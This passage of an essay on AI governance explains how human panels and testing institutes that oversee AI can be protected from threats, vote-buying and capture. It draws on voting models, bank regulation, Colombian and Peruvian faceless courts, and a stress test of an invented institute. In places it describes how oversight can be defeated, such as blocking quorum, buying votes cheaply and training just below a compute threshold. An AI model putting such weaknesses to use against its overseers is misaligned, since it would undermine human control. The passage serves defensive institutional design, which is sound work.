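| 1 | 0.03 per cent | 67 per cent |
| 2 | 0.7 per cent | 26 per cent |
| 3 | 6 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 4 | 26 per cent | 0.7 per cent |
| 5 | 67 per cent | 0.03 per cent |

If a halt requires unanimity, one frightened member can block it. If each of five members independently has a 20 per cent chance of yielding to pressure, the chance that at least one yields is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67 per cent, more than three times the chance for a single official. A panel that mainly fears missing a danger should let any two members order a halt. This will lead to more unjustified halts, but the panel can reverse those within days, whereas nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download.

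The panel also needs a rule for what happens when it reaches no decision. If a system may run unless the panel objects, an outsider who wants it to run can prevent an objection by keeping two members away from the meeting. Requiring approval first defeats this tactic, because the system then has to wait until the panel approves it.

These figures assume that members yield independently. If the same threat reaches all five and they all react alike, the panel fails 20 per cent of the time, as often as one person. Most real cases probably lie in between. Suppose that one time in ten a threat makes the whole panel yield, and that otherwise each member yields independently with probability 0.11, which keeps each member's overall risk at about 0.2. The majority then fails 11 per cent of the time. A panel can even do worse than one person if the threat is strong enough to sway most people. If each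 member independently yields with probability 0.6, the majority fails 68 per cent of the time.

Panel members are more independent if they have different employers and were appointed by different people. The International Commission of Jurists' *Colombia* (2001) describes a seven-member judicial chamber that decided whether military or civilian courts would hear a case. Congress elected all seven members from lists drawn up by the government, so the government could influence every vote through its choice of candidates. The chamber usually sided with the military courts. Three different courts chose the members of its sister body, which would have been harder to fill with allies.

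An AI oversight panel could draw its members from a university, a testing institute and a consumer group, based in more than one country. An auditor should look for anything the members still share, such as a funder, a law firm or a need for American visas.

### Turning panel members against one another

Even independent members can be cheap to influence. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who jointly own a green area. A developer wants to buy it for very little and build on it, and the sale would leave all three worse off. The developer offers each neighbour a penny for voting yes and promises to cover that neighbour's whole loss if their vote turns out to be decisive.

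Each neighbour can reason as follows. If the other two vote the same way, my vote changes nothing, so I may as well take the penny. If they split, my vote decides the outcome, but the developer will cover my loss. Voting yes is better either way, so all three do it. No single vote is then decisive, so the developer pays only three pennies in bribes.

This works in a committee of any size and under any majority rule short of unanimity. The developer has to see how each person voted, and the neighbours have to trust the promise. In the version Dal Bó (2007) published, a key condition is that the outsider can reward decisive votes differently from others.

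People who think their vote won't matter will sell it for less. According to the working paper *Collusion-Proof Vote Buying*, testimony suggests that in the 1960s the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa tried to convince jurors he had already bought the jury. The model covers bribes, but the same reasoning should apply to threats. An outsider could tell each member that the other four have already agreed, so voting no would change nothing and would get them sued.

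Members can defend themselves by talking to one another, so the panel's rules should require them to report every outside approach to their colleagues. Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, before the main vote, on switching to unanimity. If any two of five members can insist that an approval be unanimous, the outsider in the model can no longer win at almost no cost and may have to cover the losses of four members. But two stubborn members could then hold up every approval.

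It is harder to say whether individual votes should be public. Suppose that each of three members would need 40 units of money to make up for a bad result, and another 10 to make up for the public blame. If votes are secret, the outsider can reward only the result and has to compensate two members in full, which costs 2 × (40 + 10) = 100. If votes are public, the outsider can use the developer's trick on all three and pay only for the blame, which costs 3 × 10 = 30. If the two figures are swapped, the trick would cost 120, so the outsider would compensate two members in full instead. The cost is then 100 whether votes are secret or public, and public votes have the advantage that people can see whom to replace.

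When Dal Bó was writing, the European Central Bank kept its votes secret, while the Bank of England, the Bank of Japan and the US Federal Reserve published theirs. Dal Bó thinks this difference may suit the banks, since the European bank's members represent countries that might press them to put national interests first. Few people would follow how one member of an AI panel voted, so public blame for a bad vote would probably be weak and secret votes safer. The panel should still keep a sealed voting record that an auditor can open.

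### Rules that trigger action automatically

An official who controls little is hardly worth threatening, according to the model by Dal Bó and colleagues described earlier. Automatic rules reduce what an official controls. If the law requires a halt whenever a system fails a certain test, threatening the director achieves nothing, because the director can't waive the rule.

Since 1991, US law has normally given regulators 90 days to put a bank under outside control once its core capital falls to 2 per cent of its assets. They can choose another course, but they have to document why. In 1987, before this rule existed, five senators met bank regulators on behalf of Charles Keating, a campaign donor whose savings bank the regulators were investigating. The government didn't seize the bank until 1989, and its failure cost taxpayers billions of dollars.

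An automatic rule moves the pressure to whoever runs the test that triggers it. If a failed test halts a product worth $100 million, the person who decides whether the test was valid also decides whether the product is halted. Two teams should therefore run the test separately, and the oversight body should decide beforehand what counts as a valid run.

Rigid rules also go out of date. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and its developer then has two weeks to notify the European Commission. If developers halved the computing needed for a given level of ability every year, then after three years they could match a model at today's threshold with an eighth of the computing, and the rule would no longer catch it. A developer could also stop training just below the threshold. The Commission can change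 the threshold and designate models below it, which makes the rule more accurate but gives officials back some of the discretion that makes them targets for pressure.

A yearly review is a reasonable compromise as long as the old threshold stays in force until officials agree on a new one. Otherwise, an outsider could remove the threshold just by delaying the review meeting.

### Fixed publication dates and institutional signatures

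A duty to publish by a certain date makes suppression visible. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics announces the dates of its monthly jobs report far in advance. On 1 August 2025 it published weak figures, and President Trump dismissed its commissioner the same day, but by then the figures were public. When a government shutdown stopped the report that October, everyone waiting for it knew at once.

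The American AI testing centre had no publication deadlines when officials told it to stop publishing its reviews in June 2026. If the law had required a result within 60 days of each test, officials would have had to break the law openly or ask Congress to change it to stop publication. But a deadline may make testers rush, and a full report could help people misuse a model. A body can limit both problems by publishing a single page on the due date, with the conclusion, a list of unfinished work, and the name of whoever ordered any part withheld. Similarly, METR has the right to tell readers when evidence is missing from its reports on Anthropic.

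When an institution signs decisions in its own name, outsiders have less reason to single anyone out. The Court of Justice of the European Union issues one judgment per case, keeps its deliberations secret and publishes no dissents. Its judges' home governments can renew their six-year terms, but the secrecy prevents a government from finding out how its own judge voted. By contrast, the United States sanctioned Judge Kimberly Prost personally for a decision by the International Criminal Court.

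Signing a report jointly hides disagreement that readers may need to know about. If two of five experts think a model is dangerous, a report that simply calls the risk acceptable is misleading. The body can publish the minority's arguments without naming the experts who made them.

### Spare people, spare records and separate bodies

A named deputy lets work continue when the director leaves, as described in the section on staffing, but only if the same event doesn't remove both. In November 1985, M-19 guerrillas seized the Palace of Justice in Bogotá. The army and police stormed the building, and 91 people died, including the president of Colombia's Supreme Court and nine other members (Cumaraswamy, 1998, *Report on the mission of the Special Rapporteur to Colombia*). Fire destroyed much of the building, and some people suspected that the guerrillas wanted to burn extradition records.

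A single lawsuit could name both a director and a deputy who signed the same report. The deputy should therefore sometimes stay out of a contentious case, and someone else should keep a copy of the evidence in another place. This takes up senior staff time. It also creates a second person who can issue orders, so the rules have to make clear when the deputy's authority begins.

Separate oversight bodies in different countries protect against pressure strong enough to sway a whole institution. After the second fatal crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, in March 2019, the US Federal Aviation Administration at first found no basis for grounding the aircraft. China had already grounded it, and Britain and the EU then did the same, so the US regulator alone could not keep it flying everywhere. The United States grounded it on 13 March.

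The same regulators had been much less independent when they first approved the aircraft, because the others relied heavily on the American assessment. AI testing institutes could repeat that mistake. If an American and a British institute each had a 20 per cent chance of softening a finding, the chance of both doing so would be 4 per cent, but only if they worked separately. Both also depend on AI companies for access to models before release, so a company that withdrew its cooperation could weaken both at once.

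It also helps if evaluators have different funders, because a government can halve its own institute's budget but not that of an evaluator funded by donations. But two evaluators need two sets of experts, who are scarce, and companies may give the best access to the more lenient one. Both evaluators should therefore test a few of the same models and publish their results on the same day, before either has seen the other's.

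### The faceless judges of Colombia and Peru

Hiding the identities of decision-makers is the most drastic of these measures, and two countries have tried it with judges. Colombia created special courts in 1987 because powerful criminal organisations were threatening judicial staff and so influencing their decisions. The courts kept the names of judges, prosecutors and some witnesses secret. When Cumaraswamy, the UN's investigator on judicial independence, visited in 1996, they were handling about 30,000 of the country's 1.6 million cases.

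Peru introduced similar courts in 1992, during its war with the Shining Path guerrillas. United Nations (1998) describes small courtrooms, often inside prisons, with a large one-way mirror. The judges sat behind the mirror, used code numbers instead of names and spoke through microphones that distorted their voices. The sound system sometimes worked so badly that defendants couldn't understand the judges.

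We don't know whether anonymity reduced attacks. Cumaraswamy found no reliable data on the outcomes of the Colombian cases, so he couldn't assess the courts' impact. Attacks on Colombian judges had increased in the years before his visit, and 13 of the 26 jurists killed for their work worldwide in 1996 were Colombian. But violence was rising generally, and there might have been more attacks if the judges had been named.

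In July 1999, Colombia replaced the courts with specialised ones that kept some of the old features. Threats have continued. EUAA's *People involved in the justice system* reports that in April 2024 an armed group declared judges and prosecutors in one region to be military targets and named two women in the judiciary.

In Peru, judges were not targets of terrorist violence between 1992 and 1997. The UN report concludes that hiding their identities was unnecessary, but the lack of attacks could also mean that it worked. The judges' testimony counts against that. They said they didn't feel protected, because people could easily discover who they were, especially in small towns. The police had also captured the Shining Path's leader in 1992, which weakened the movement and may explain why judges were not attacked.

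Peru's justice minister told a United Nations committee that the courts should end only when terrorism did. The government abolished them in October 1997, citing a reduced threat, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Country Report on Human Rights Practices 1997*. Human Rights Watch's *World Report 1998* instead attributes the decision to intense criticism at home and abroad.

The courts had already done serious harm. By the end of 1997, Peru had pardoned and released 360 people after a special commission reviewed their cases, and many more petitions were waiting. Anonymity was only one cause of these wrongful convictions. Defence lawyers also had very little time, and they couldn't question the police officers who had investigated their clients.

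In 1999 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights ruled on the case of four Chileans whom anonymous judges in a Peruvian military court had convicted of treason. It held that defendants who don't know who their judge is can't assess whether the judge is competent. Peruvian law also barred these judges from withdrawing from a case, even if they knew of a personal conflict. The Court found a violation of the right to a competent, independent and impartial tribunal, for these reasons and because the armed forces were both fighting the insurgents and trying them.

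Secrecy also made it hard to hold the judges to account afterwards. In another case that year, Peru's government told the Inter-American Court of Human Rights that it couldn't call one investigating judge as a witness because it knew him only by his code number.

In Colombia, anonymity made it possible to count one witness twice. Prosecutors charged 12 members of an oil workers' union with terrorism, partly on the word of at least four secret informants. An official review found that some of these informants were the same person. The prosecutor's office confirmed this but refused to cancel the arrests.

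### Which AI overseers could stay anonymous

The Peruvian defendants needed to know who their judges were because they had no other way to check the decision. A developer whose model fails a test can repeat the test without knowing who ran it first. This suggests that in AI oversight, people who produce evidence others can check may stay anonymous, but people who use power over someone should be known to those their decisions affect.

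| Role | Hide the name from the public? | Hide it from the affected company? |
|---|---|---|
| Tester whose results others can repeat | Yes | Usually |
| Reviewer of flagged conversations | Yes | Yes, unless the company employs them |
| Embedded evaluator | Yes, if they wish | Impossible |
| Panel member who can halt a system | No, but the individual vote can be secret | No |
| Official who imposes fines or hears appeals | No | No |
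| Whistleblower | Yes | Yes, but no penalty should rest on their word alone |

An independent person has to hold the list of the testers' real names, check it for conflicts of interest and make sure no one appears twice. The company should be able to ask that person to remove a tester who, for example, owns shares in a competitor. If a dispute reaches court, the judge should be able to learn every name.

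Anonymity also gives little protection to small teams. Anyone who knows the field could probably name most of the six people METR has placed at Anthropic, much as Peruvians in small towns worked out who the judges were. Employers shouldn't promise anonymity to staff who can be identified from a conference programme or a professional networking site.

### When the overseers themselves are wrong

The main objection to all these safeguards is that they protect bad overseers as well as good ones. A panel can be wrong, sympathetic to one company or abusive, and making it harder to influence also makes it harder to correct. In Peru, for example, measures meant to protect judges left innocent people in prison.

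Overseers need a way to be corrected, but threats are a poor one because they work equally well against correct decisions. An oversight body can accept influence only through channels that leave a record. A minister or company that wants a different result would then have to ask in writing, and the body would keep the request on file.

An appeal should go to people who took no part in the original decision. Overseers also need the right to appeal when they are punished. The International Commission of Jurists reports that in July 1999 Colombia's Supreme Court ruled for six magistrates whom the disciplinary chamber had punished without any chance to appeal. When an overseer halts an AI system, the halt should normally stay in force during the appeal, so the appeal body has to decide quickly. If the system helps to diagnose patients, even a week's delay could do harm.

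Published reasons let outsiders find mistakes that neither side has appealed against. An auditor can also open the sealed votes and check whether one member always favours the same company. The auditor shouldn't be able to change decisions, because that power would make them the person to threaten.

Fixed terms ensure that even a badly chosen overseer eventually leaves. Colombia's highest judges served eight years and couldn't be reappointed, so they had no reason to please anyone in the hope of a second term. However, seven of the Supreme Court's 23 judges were due to leave at about the same time in 1999. Whoever controls the appointments when many judges leave together can change a court's direction, so an oversight body should stagger its members' terms.

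Renewable terms need more care. In a statement about a judge in Peru, the Ibero-American group of the International Association of Judges (2026) insisted that periodic reviews of judges follow strictly technical criteria and never serve as a reprisal. It is hard to prove that a review meets this standard, because a hostile reviewer can nearly always find a technical fault. A single long term avoids the problem, but a mediocre overseer would then stay for years.

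These checks are good at correcting individual mistakes but much weaker when a body's whole approach is wrong, for instance if it is far too strict with every small developer. In that case, elected lawmakers should be able to change the body's mandate, but only publicly and only for future decisions. Someone who wants a particular model approved next week would then gain little from pressuring the lawmakers.

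### A stress test for one day

An auditor can find out in a day how much of this works in practice. The auditor simulates four shocks and has staff carry out real tasks under each, because people tend to be too optimistic when they only describe what they would do.

An invented testing institute has 20 staff, a budget of $6 million a year and $1 million in reserve. Its 12 testers each work 200 days a year, and an evaluation takes one person 60 days, so they can complete 40 a year. They currently receive 30 requests a year. The table shows what the auditor might find.

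| Shock | Task for the staff | What stops | How soon | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the director | The deputy issues a mock halt order without calling the director | Halt orders, because only the director can sign them | At once | The company under investigation, which has no reason to complain |
| Sue the lead evaluator | A colleague repeats part of the latest evaluation and defends its conclusion | Tests of one company's models | Two weeks | Nobody outside |
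| Halve the budget | The finance officer lists which bills to pay each month | Repeat tests, then salaries | Four months | Staff |
| Triple the caseload | The head of testing chooses what to drop from 90 requests | 50 evaluations a year | The first month | Nobody, unless the institute publishes what it declined |

The institute's reserve would last four months because it spends $500,000 a month and would receive only $250,000. When the caseload triples, the head of testing may offer to complete all 90 evaluations. Each would then get 27 days of work instead of 60, and the auditor should ask which checks the testers would leave out. AI monitors might continue to flag problems throughout, but somebody would still have to read the alerts.

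Each task takes an hour or two, so there is time at the end of the day to combine two shocks. Real shocks often happen together. For example, a new government may dismiss a director and cut the budget in the same month. At the invented institute, the auditor removes the director and sues the lead evaluator at once. Only the director can approve legal fees, so the evaluator has no lawyer.

The auditor should first repair the functions whose loss nobody outside the institute would notice, because an outsider could stop those without facing public consequences. At the institute, that means training a second person to test the company's models and publishing a quarterly count of declined requests. The auditor should give the full results only to the board, since the completed table would show a hostile reader where to apply pressure, and publish a summary once the institute has fixed the worst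 gaps.
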